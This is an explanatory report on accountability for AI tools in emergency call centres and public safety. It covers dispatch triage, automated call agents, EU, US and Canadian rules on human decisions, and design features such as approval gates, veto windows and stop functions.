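# Accountability for AI Recommendations in Emergencies and Public Safety

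## What AI recommends in emergencies and what accountability requires

Police forces, fire departments and emergency call centres use artificial intelligence (AI) in deciding who gets help, how soon and in what form. The software transcribes and translates calls, sorts them by urgency, scans camera feeds for weapons, estimates the size of crowds and sends warnings to people near a disaster. A person usually makes the final decision, but sometimes the software makes it and a person learns of it afterwards or not at all.

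Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. When an AI system is involved, that duty could fall on the agency (the public body that uses the system), the vendor (the company that builds or sells it) or the operator (the person who receives its output at work, such as a dispatcher or patrol officer). Each controls a different part of what happens.

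### From the call to the outcome

Emergency dispatch has changed little since the 1980s. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, the police chief of Beaumont, California, describes a person answering the call, entering information into a computer system, setting a priority and sending an officer. AI can now play a part in any of these steps. Suppose a man collapses in his kitchen and his wife dials 911, the US emergency number.

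1. The wife supplies the input. She chooses her words, but not the background noise or the quality of the line.
2. The phone system sends her call to a free call-taker, a queue or an automated agent. The agency sets the routing rules and the vendor's software applies them.
3. A model turns her speech into an output: a transcript, an address, perhaps a suggested category or next question. The vendor controls how the model works. The agency controls which functions it buys and switches on.
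4. The operator compares that output with what the wife is saying, sets the priority and sends an ambulance. The decision belongs to the operator, although the agency's protocol and the number of calls waiting limit how much checking is possible.
5. The ambulance crew decides how to approach and treat the patient. The crew controls its own conduct but starts from whatever the dispatcher passed on.
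6. The man lives or dies. Nobody fully controls that, and he may have been past saving before the phone rang.

A mistake near the top of this list tends to carry through to the bottom. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, cite a finding by Professor Hal Pepinsky about how patrol officers decided whether to report an offence. If the dispatcher had named no offence, the chance that the officer would report one was practically zero. Those labels came from humans, but there is little reason to expect officers to be more sceptical of a label that a model suggested and a dispatcher let through, since it looks the same to them.

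Cottrell and Hsiung describe the dispatcher as the first checkpoint in a pipeline from the console to the patrol car, but warn that an undertrained dispatcher may feed bad data into it. The dispatcher, who is supposed to catch the model's errors, can therefore add new ones, and anyone reviewing the case later has to separate the dispatcher's errors from the model's.

### Five kinds of output

AI outputs differ in how much they leave to the operator. A simple way to sort them is by what happens if the operator does nothing.

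| The system... | If the operator does nothing | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| informs | Nothing follows | Crowd policing: a display shows how many people are in a square |
| ranks | Some people wait longer than others | Dispatch: software moves a call up or down the queue |
| recommends | Nothing follows | Weapon detection: an alert advises a guard to call the police about a possible gun at a school |
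| acts unless stopped | The action goes ahead | Disaster warning: an evacuation message goes out after one minute unless a duty officer cancels it |
| acts alone | The action has already happened | Dispatch: an automated agent answers a call and deals with it |

Systems that inform or recommend usually have a *human in the loop*, meaning that nothing happens until a person approves it. A system with a *human on the loop* acts unless a person stops it within a limited time. When a system acts alone, people control it only beforehand, by setting the conditions under which it runs.

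Transcription and translation are the clearest cases of informing. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of case studies from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), covers tools that transcribe calls, pick out urgent keywords and translate for callers who speak another language. Errors can still be serious, because a wrong address in a transcript can send the ambulance to the wrong street.

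Some products fall between informing and recommending. Snohomish County, in Washington State, is piloting an assistant named Cora that takes notes during live 911 calls and offers dispatchers questions suited to the emergency. According to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, Cora provides reference points and does not tell dispatchers what to ask. That describes the design fairly, but a tired dispatcher may treat a question on the screen as an instruction.

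Ranking emergency calls changes who waits, even when a human still sends the ambulance. Answering calls in the order they arrive can also delay urgent ones. In New Orleans, rush-hour crashes used to bring hundreds of calls about the same wreck, and a person calling about a heart attack had to wait behind them, the chief technology officer of Carbyne, the vendor there, told Government Technology.

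The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the 911 service in New Orleans, uses an AI agent that acts alone within narrow limits. According to the district's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI*, the agent answers a call only when responders already know about a crash, every operator is busy, and the call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. It then asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Any reply other than "yes", in whatever language, sends the call to a human, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). Sending unclear cases to a human is sensible, but a passenger in the wrecked car who is calling because the driver has stopped breathing would also answer "yes".

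Elsewhere, automated agents handle a wider range of tasks but start with less urgent calls. Snohomish County's non-emergency line uses a virtual assistant, Ava, which has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024. Ava transfers a call to a 911 dispatcher when it identifies an emergency, and KIRO 7 reports that callers can also ask for a human. In Monterey County, California, the 911 director told NTIA that an AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, without a call-taker.

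The starkest example in NTIA's collection is a scenario for a building collapse. Software finds the area producing the most calls, and the phone system plays every caller there a recorded message with safety and evacuation instructions. Callers elsewhere reach a live person. This frees staff when they are busiest, but the callers nearest the rubble, who are presumably the most likely to be trapped or hurt, hear a recording.

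These cases are hard to reconcile with a claim that vendors often make. Intrado (2026), a large supplier of 911 technology, states that a person must expressly authorise every real-world decision an AI system makes, including sending out units and closing incidents. That may well describe how ambulances are sent today, but it is too strong as a description of everything AI does in call centres, because turning a caller away is also a decision. Deciding that nobody needs to come can do as much damage as sending the wrong unit, and it is harder to notice.

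### How common the tools are

AI is now common in American 911 centres, though the figures are imprecise. In December 2026, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals put the share of 911 centres using, piloting or evaluating AI at 42%. That figure combines centres that rely on AI every shift with those still deciding whether to try it, and it is based on individuals' answers, not a census of centres. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

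Other figures from 2026 are not fully consistent with this one. Intrado reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, which is hard to reconcile with only 42% of centres even evaluating it, unless larger centres adopted it first or the two surveys defined "using" differently. Verizon (2026) reports that daily use across public safety almost tripled in a year to nearly 32%, based on a survey by Lexipol Media Group. Mark43, which sells software to police forces, reports that 49% of US first responders use AI to support live video surveillance and facial recognition. All three companies sell to the agencies they describe, so their numbers should be treated with some caution, though AI use is probably rising. None of these figures separates centres that use AI to type up calls from those that use it to answer them, and that difference matters more for accountability than the total.

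### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability narrowly enough to test. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and in everyday speech it can mean almost anything good about a public body.

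In Bovens's definition, the actor can be one official or a whole organisation, but must be under an obligation, so a press release that an agency issues voluntarily does not count. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose any. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get a wrong put right.

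Suppose the wife's call in the example above had waited eleven minutes. The agency might have to answer to the city council, a court, an inspector or auditor, and residents' groups, and the dispatcher to a professional body. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, since each forum wants different information and applies its own standard. A court will want to know whether the agency broke the law, while a council may care more about whether the software was worth buying. The forums also face the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to the result that an outsider struggles to work out who did what.

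Accountability requires transparency, but transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. In New Orleans, the head of OPCD described the crash-call tool on NTIA's public web page in August 2024. The public argument came two years later, after the Shreveport Times wrote that the city would use AI instead of a human to answer 911 calls. Poltorak (2026) notes in *911 gets an AI assist* that this "wasn't exactly news". OPCD called the story highly inaccurate and publicly explained when the tool runs and what sends a call to a human. The press had become an informal forum for accountability, although the the claim that started the argument was mistaken.

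Bovens also distinguishes accountability from other kinds of control. Control includes anything that steers conduct in advance, such as an order, a budget or a law. Accountability is the kind of control that works by making people explain their conduct afterwards. Having a human in the loop is therefore a form of control, but it doesn't guarantee accountability. If an agency requires a dispatcher to approve every recommendation, but nobody can ask why the dispatcher approved a bad one, there is no accountability. An agency can also be fully accountable for a system that acts without human approval.

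Three other ideas get confused with accountability, and an error in Arkansas helps distinguish them. Craighead County uses an AI agent, nicknamed Lezle, for non-emergency calls. Early on, Lezle told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county would always have sent an officer, according to Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, which draws on a local television report.

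Lezle's instruction was a cause of the officer's absence. Blame depends on what the people who set Lezle up should have foreseen; a dispatcher who never heard the call did nothing wrong. Compensation would depend on whether a caller suffered harm and on what the law allows, and an insurer might have to pay without being at fault. None of this settles who has to explain the error, or to whom. Dispatchers in Craighead County take such problems to administrators, who fix them or pass them to the programmers. This is a good way to repair software, but it amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense only if someone can question the people responsible and they may face consequences for their answers.

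*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, who says that holding someone to account includes establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility. The actor must explain their conduct to the forum before anyone knows whether they did something wrong, and this obligation also binds those who turn out to have acted well. Theories of who ought to carry the responsibility start from this obligation.

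### Why emergencies strain it

Time pressure makes accountability difficult. A dispatcher who accepts an AI suggestion within seconds may later have no reason to give except that it was on the screen. Call centres were short of staff before they began using AI, and Ramos describes long hours, high turnover and burnout. The New Orleans tool starts only when every operator is busy, which makes sense as a way to shorten the queue but means that no call-taker is free to monitor it when it starts.

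Operators also work with incomplete and unreliable information. Callers panic, give the wrong street or describe a stroke as drunkenness. A forum reviews the case months later, when the outcome is known, and a choice that was reasonable at the time can look careless. To judge the choice fairly, the forum has to establish what the operator knew when making it, which now requires checking what the model displayed and what it left out.

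Harm in an emergency often can't be undone. An agency can reissue a wrongly refused parking permit, but a finding against it won't help someone whose ambulance arrived too late. Accountability is still useful because, as Bovens points out, people who expect questions tend to behave differently beforehand. But it gives little protection to the first person affected by a new kind of error, which is why so much of the effort in public safety goes into controls that work before the system acts.

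Finally, the people affected by these systems cannot switch to another service, whereas someone unhappy with a bank's chatbot can change banks. A 911 caller has only one number to dial, had no part in choosing the vendor and may not know that software is sorting the call. Snohomish County lets callers to its non-emergency line ask for a human. In NTIA's collapse scenario, the caller's location determines whether they hear a person or a recording.

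## Laws and guidelines that require a human decision

Few laws flatly forbid an AI system from making an emergency decision alone. Most have weaker requirements, such as that a person be able to overrule the system or review the case if someone complains. How much these requirements achieve depends on what the dispatcher has time to do.

A hypothetical case helps to compare them. Suppose the wife from the earlier example tells 911 that her husband is on the kitchen floor, snoring. The sound is actually the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest. Software transcribes the call, compares it with past calls and recommends lowering it from the highest priority to the second-highest. The dispatcher clicks "accept" after three seconds, and the ambulance arrives eight minutes later than it otherwise would have.

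### Emergency calls in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict duties on high-risk AI systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024), by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the entry on emergency services. The entry covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or decide the order in which they go, and systems for emergency patient triage. Agencies may still use these systems, but they and their vendors take on extra duties.

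The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that a vendor cannot avoid those duties by leaving the final decision to a dispatcher. Classification depends on what a system is for, and adding a human does not change that. One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the imaginary tool that downgraded the husband's call. Software examines calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to any that seem life-threatening, while the call-taker still decides their priority. The Commission counts this software as high-risk because, like the imaginary tool, it sorts calls into those that are life-threatening and those that are not.

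The boundary is less clear for transcription. According to the Commission, the emergency-call entry does not cover a system that transcribes poor-quality calls and identifies relevant keywords, since it helps the call-taker without classifying the call. But the entry does cover an assistant that transcribes the call, compares it with earlier ones and picks out keywords that might indicate a medical emergency, supposedly because this helps to classify the call by severity. The two could look almost the same on a dispatcher's screen, particularly if the transcription tool shows "not breathing" in red. Vendors also have an obvious incentive to describe their products as transcription.

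However, splitting a product into parts does not exempt it from the rule. When a transcription module feeds a module that ranks calls, the Commission treats the two as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that pass tasks to one another.

A system on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for instance, they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. Human involvement can matter here, but only as evidence that the system's task really is minor or preparatory. Two of the Commission's wildfire examples show how fine the distinction is:

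- A system that interprets weather data before a probable fire, so that analysts and a commander can decide where to place crews in advance, is exempt as preparation.
- A system that gives staff a clear recommendation on how to allocate crews to contain a fire is high-risk, although it "does not replace human decision-making".

The vendor of the downgrading tool seems to have only a weak argument that its recommendation merely prepares the dispatcher's assessment. The tool rates how urgently a man who is already on the floor needs an ambulance, whereas the weather system runs before anyone needs help, and people evaluate its results before acting on them. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's health, which a tool that estimates how ill a patient is arguably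 does.

None of this is settled law yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which sets out the general principles, says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt final versions by the end of the year. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a lawyers' briefing dated 12 November, still called them draft guidance. The wording of the examples may therefore change, but the principle that a human decision-maker does not remove high-risk status follows closely from how the Act defines its categories.

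### Being able to overrule the system

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires the vendor to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. For the downgrading tool they would mean roughly the following:

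1. *Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it.* The dispatcher would need to know, for example, that the tool confuses gasping with snoring.
2. *Remain aware of automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag.
3. *Interpret its output correctly.* If the screen shows "priority 2, 91%", the dispatcher has to know what the 91% measures.
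4. *Disregard, override or reverse its output*, or decide not to use it at all in a particular case.
5. *Intervene or stop it*, so that it halts in a safe state. In a call centre the phones keep ringing, so a safe state must include some way of sorting calls without the tool.

Article 14 qualifies all five with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require a person to approve each output. A system with a human on the loop could comply if that person had a realistic chance to stop it. For certain biometric systems, the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police, but it has no such rule for emergency calls. Intrado's claim that a person must expressly authorise every real-world decision therefore goes further than the Act.

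Article 14 also places duties mainly on the vendor. Article 26(2), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the agency to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A dispatcher who needs a supervisor's permission to reject a recommendation arguably lacks the authority, and one handling three calls at once arguably lacks the support.

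Article 26(3), though, lets agencies organise their own resources, and the Act does not limit how many calls one person may oversee or set a minimum time for checking a recommendation. This matters for tools like the New Orleans crash-call agent, which runs only when every operator is busy. The Act does not apply in New Orleans, but a European agency with a similar tool would have to explain who was overseeing it at those moments.

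*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines another weakness in the division of duties between vendor and agency. Article 14 makes the vendor responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the agency. The vendor controls some of its causes, such as a confusing screen, but not others, such as workload, fatigue and training. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat a paragraph in the user manual as enough to meet the duty. They argue that the Act demands more, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that agencies should share the duty under Article 26(2) as far as they control the causes. This reading of Article 26 is plausible, but the article does not mention automation bias, and an agency could contest it.

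Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about the opposite error, in which operators reject good recommendations. This might happen if a vendor anxious to comply designs its tool to cast doubt on its own outputs. If dispatchers refuse every downgrade, more calls stay at the highest priority, and the next person in cardiac arrest may have to wait while an ambulance crew treats a sprained ankle.

Under Article 26(11), agencies must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. This duty is awkward in emergency work, since a call-taker could hardly read out a notice to someone whose husband has collapsed. An agency might give general notice on its website or in a short recorded message, but the article does not specify how or when it must inform people.

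EENA wrote in 2024 that the obligations on emergency services were "relatively light" and often matched existing processes, although monitoring, testing and documenting them might take significant work. The obligations may be light for a well-staffed centre that already trains people on its software, but this seems less likely for a centre that cannot fill its shifts.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

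The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, including those for emergency calls.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that vendors can follow to be presumed compliant. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until the others are published, vendors have no official specification for effective oversight of a dispatch tool. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give "remain aware" some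 testable meaning.

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. It also describes a transitional rule under which the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as originally adopted instead set a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030. A dispatch tool that an agency installs in 2026 could therefore run for years before these duties apply to it.

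### Decisions without a human in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An ambulance delay that could kill someone would surely qualify as significant, so the dispute would be over whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

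If Article 22 applies, the agency can make an automated decision only when it is necessary for a contract, when the person has given explicit consent, or when a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Someone who calls 112, the EU's emergency number, has no contract with the ambulance service, and an unconscious patient cannot consent. In practice, the agency would need a specific law.

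The GDPR generally allows organisations to use health data to protect someone's life if the person cannot consent. But that ground is not enough for solely automated decisions under Article 22(4), which requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. An agency may therefore be allowed to record that a patient has stopped breathing but not to let software alone decide how to respond.

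Police work often comes under another law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which covers authorities when they prevent or investigate crime or protect the public from threats. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law may authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The Directive has no exception for consent. Because it is a directive, its effect depends on the national laws that implement it. A control room that serves both police and ambulances may have to apply the Directive to a reported burglary and the GDPR to a report that someone has collapsed.

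The GDPR may change under a separate omnibus on data rules. The Commission's proposal would have altered Article 22, but the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise among member states because it appeared to drop those changes. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and the existing wording remains in force for now.

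### When a score becomes the decision

The obvious way around Article 22 is to have software produce a score and a person sign off on it. The CJEU dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the figure to banks. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman whom the Court calls OQ asked how SCHUFA had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that it merely supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

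A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a solely automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, a question that GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR's 'Automated Decision-Making' Rules* reproduces. The CJEU held that it could. Its reasoning went in four steps:

1. "Decision" in Article 22 is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating a probability about someone.
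2. SCHUFA produced that result by automated means from personal data.
3. The result had significant effects, because a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.
4. Treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it did not refuse the loan, and OQ could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

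Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that the narrower reading would allow circumvention of Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it. That would help the man on the kitchen floor, who could not have objected.

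Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score counts as the decision when the person receiving it relies on it so heavily that it largely determines the outcome. The judgment sets no percentage for this. An agency could begin to assess its own reliance on a tool by counting how often its dispatchers reject recommendations to lower a call's priority, because the Court looked at what happened to people with low scores, not at how often banks and SCHUFA agreed in general. An overall rate could hide this reliance. Dispatchers might change 15% of a tool's outputs, mostly by raising the priority, and still reject only 1% of its recommendations to lower it.

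Even a figure that low doesn't prove that Article 22 applies, because dispatchers who check carefully would also reject few recommendations from an excellent tool. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* takes the view that the rules on automated decisions don't apply where a person at the bank really decides, but that the person's involvement must rest on real reflection and not be a pretence. On that view, the three-second click probably doesn't count as a human decision, because it leaves almost no time to compare the recommendation with what the wife said.

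Emergency dispatch also differs from SCHUFA in structure. That case involved a scoring company, a bank and a customer, and the Court worried about a gap in legal protection between the company and the bank. A dispatch agency usually runs the vendor's software itself, so the patient's family can take their questions to the agency, which narrows the gap. A court might then focus on whether the dispatcher truly decided, without treating the recommendation itself as a decision. SCHUFA is a closer parallel where one body answers 112 calls and passes a priority to a separate ambulance service, which sends vehicles in that order without hearing the call.

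Adding a dispatcher leaves the tool high-risk under the AI Act, but a dispatcher who really decides can take the agency outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The agency therefore has a reason to claim that its dispatchers exercise judgement, even when the queue leaves them little chance to.

### Rules in the United States and Canada

The closest US federal equivalent is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It covers federal agencies' own use of AI and defines a use as high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For those uses, agencies must ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. They must also train operators and, where appropriate,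 give affected people a way to seek human review. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use.

M-25-21 doesn't cover most emergency calls, because cities, counties and states run most 911 centres. It could apply to a federal centre that dispatches crews to wildfires on federal land. Even there, an agency could argue that the "principal basis" for a downgrade was what the caller said and that the software's recommendation merely supported it. SCHUFA suggests a better test, which is to look at what usually happens after the system gives a particular output.

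Canada is more exact about the human's role. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments and covers technology that assists officials' judgement as well as technology that replaces it. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels:

| Level | Expected effect of the decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
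| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | People must intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | People must intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |

Most Canadian 911 services are local or provincial, so the Directive doesn't bind them either, but its levels are a useful test for the downgrading tool. It is better to rate the tool by the worst call than by the typical one, because its rare errors can kill. Death is irreversible, so the tool would be Level IV. A department that considered the typical call might instead choose Level II and let the software decide alone, since most of the patients were never in danger and most downgrades do no harm.

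### Life-and-death decisions

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted the broadest principle in November 2021, in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The Recommendation accepts that people may choose to hand control to AI in limited contexts, but it says that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility and that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It is not legally binding, and "as a rule" allows exceptions that the text doesn't list.

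UNESCO's principle that a person should make life-and-death decisions is hard to apply in dispatch, mainly because it is difficult to recognise which decisions it covers. Sending armed officers into a school is plainly a matter of life and death. Moving a call down one place in the queue seems routine, because the call is moved on the basis that nobody seems to be dying. If the tool is wrong about that, the decision was one that UNESCO would reserve for a person, but nobody learns this until the ambulance arrives. A workable version of the principle would have to cover every decision that could turn out to be fatal, including most decisions to send help later or not at all.

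### What a three-second click satisfies

The table compares the downgrading tool with each law and guideline. It assumes that each one applied and that the dispatcher had an override button, a day's training and other calls waiting.

| Text | Does it cover the recommendation? | What the click achieves |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the Commission's draft reading | The override button exists, but the agency may still fail to provide the necessary support |
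| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the click is not a real decision, or if SCHUFA extends to the tool's output | Gives the agency its best argument that a human decided |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | The same question arises, for police calls | As under the GDPR, subject to national law |
| M-25-21 | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the priority | Counts as oversight, though "suitable" is open to dispute |
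| Canada's Directive | Yes, since it covers tools that assist judgement | At Levels III and IV, a person formally made the final decision |
| UNESCO Recommendation | In principle, as the outcome could be death | Keeps the decision from formally passing to the machine |

A dispatcher's click helps an agency show compliance most under Canada's Directive, which requires a person to make the final decision. The agency can point to a name and a time beside every downgrade, but that record can mean very little. The AI Act's rule that a person must be able to overrule the system sounds less strict, and its requirements of competence, authority and support are vaguer. But they direct attention to whether the dispatcher could have decided otherwise, which is probably the more useful question in a busy call centre.

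It is also difficult to establish after a single death whether automation bias influenced the dispatcher's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision will rarely show this, since a careful dispatcher might have accepted the same recommendation. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including what staff learned about the bias and how quickly they made decisions. An expert could learn little from one three-second acceptance. But if nearly every acceptance took three seconds, whether the call was about a sprained ankle or a man who had stopped breathing, the agency would struggle to argue that its dispatchers had been making the decisions themselves.

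## Design features that stop a system from acting alone

The imaginary dispatcher who accepted a downgrade after three seconds was using software that lowered a call's priority only when the dispatcher clicked to accept. Its designers could have made it lower the priority automatically after thirty seconds unless the dispatcher objected, or given it no way to lower priorities. The law rarely requires one of these designs over the others, even though only the automatic one would downgrade a call while the dispatcher was busy with another caller.

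### Levels of automation

Engineers have graded this kind of authority since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which is now the usual reference. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle of the scale matters most for dispatch:

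| Level | The computer... | With the downgrading tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | suggests one option | The screen shows "priority 2?" and the dispatcher types in a priority |
| 5 | carries out the option if the human approves | The dispatcher clicks "accept" and the software changes the priority |
| 6 | gives the human a limited time to veto | The priority changes after thirty seconds unless the dispatcher objects |
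| 7 | acts, then always informs the human | The priority changes and a notice appears |

At level 5, a dispatcher who does nothing has refused the change, but at level 6 doing nothing allows it.

The 2000 paper also split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. A dispatch system might transcribe every call without asking anyone but leave the choice of priority at level 4. Giving a level for each stage is more precise than calling the whole system "human in the loop", because it shows which step the human controls.

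Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to consider first how a given level of automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skills, and then how reliable the automation was and what consequences its errors would have. They accepted high levels for gathering and analysing information if the system was reliable, but preferred lower levels for risky decisions, except where a person would have no time to respond. One limit of the scale is that it counts both careful and reflexive approvals as level 5.

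### What happens when nobody acts

Designers have several ways to keep a system at the lower levels, or to limit the damage at the higher ones.

| Design | What triggers it | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The system proposes an action that needs approval | One authorised person | The action stays blocked |
| Veto window | The system announces an action and starts a countdown | Anyone with the power to cancel | The action goes ahead |
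| Two-person approval | The system proposes an especially grave action | Two authorised people, separately | The action stays blocked |
| Restricted permissions | The system attempts something its account does not allow | Nobody | The attempt fails |
| Stop function | A person notices that something is wrong | That person | The system keeps running |
| Safe default | A fault, a lost connection or a missing answer | Nobody | The system falls back to a state that the agency chose in advance |

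An approval gate is a technical block that holds an action until an authorised person releases it. Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software searches security-camera footage for guns, describes something close to this in a press release. The software spots a weapon in a fraction of a second, the company's monitoring staff verify it "in as little as three seconds", and the response can begin two seconds later. It can include sending police, locking doors and sounding alarms.

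Three seconds may be enough for a reviewer to recognise a rifle in a clear picture, but one verification can trigger several actions with very different risks. A guard can unlock a door almost at once, whereas armed officers looking for a gunman are harder to call off. It would be safer to let the first reviewer lock the doors and make the police response wait for a second look, at least when the picture is unclear.

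Gates can fail because the reviewer makes a mistake or because an approval covers more than the reviewer saw. If a supervisor approves an evacuation of three streets and the software then extends the area to nine, the old approval should no longer count. A gate also can't help when the system misses an event, because the system never proposes an action to review. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but did not detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. No court has ruled on the allegation.

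The most important feature of a veto window is how much of it a person can use. Suppose an evacuation message goes out after one minute unless a duty officer cancels it. If the notice takes ten seconds to reach the officer's phone, and the officer needs fifteen seconds to pick it up and unlock it and thirty to read the map, five seconds remain to decide and press "cancel". An officer who is away from the phone for that minute cannot cancel the message.

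The notice may also never arrive, or arrive among so many others that nobody looks. Investigators found both problems in the digital alert system at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 21 people in May 2022. Bruggeman (2022) reports in *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* that poor Wi-Fi and frequent notifications had weakened the system. Those alerts told teachers to secure their classrooms, but a request for a veto can get lost in the same way, and the software would then count the silence as consent. With an approval gate on the same network, a lost request would instead hold back a warning that people needed. Neither design is safer in general, and agencies sometimes avoid the choice by pre-authorising an automatic action within fixed limits.

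Two-person approval, which the AI Act requires for some biometric matches, works well only if the two people judge separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves one bad recommendation in ten. If their errors are independent, both will approve only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first's approval and just agrees, the rate stays at one in ten, even though the log shows two approvals. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good recommendations. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, the pair will block nearly 10%, because either reviewer can reject a recommendation. That is tolerable when the recommendation is to force entry into someone's home, but probably not when it is to send an ambulance.

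Restricted permissions work without anyone's attention, which makes them attractive in a busy control room. An agent with read-only access to the call queue cannot reorder it, however confident its output. These restrictions mostly fail when someone loosens them for convenience. For example, an installer gives the agent an administrator's account because the narrower one caused errors, and nobody changes it back.

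A stop button may prevent the next evacuation message, but it cannot recall one that has already reached 40,000 phones, so the agency also needs to be able to send a correction by the same route. Somebody must have the authority to press the button without first calling a manager.

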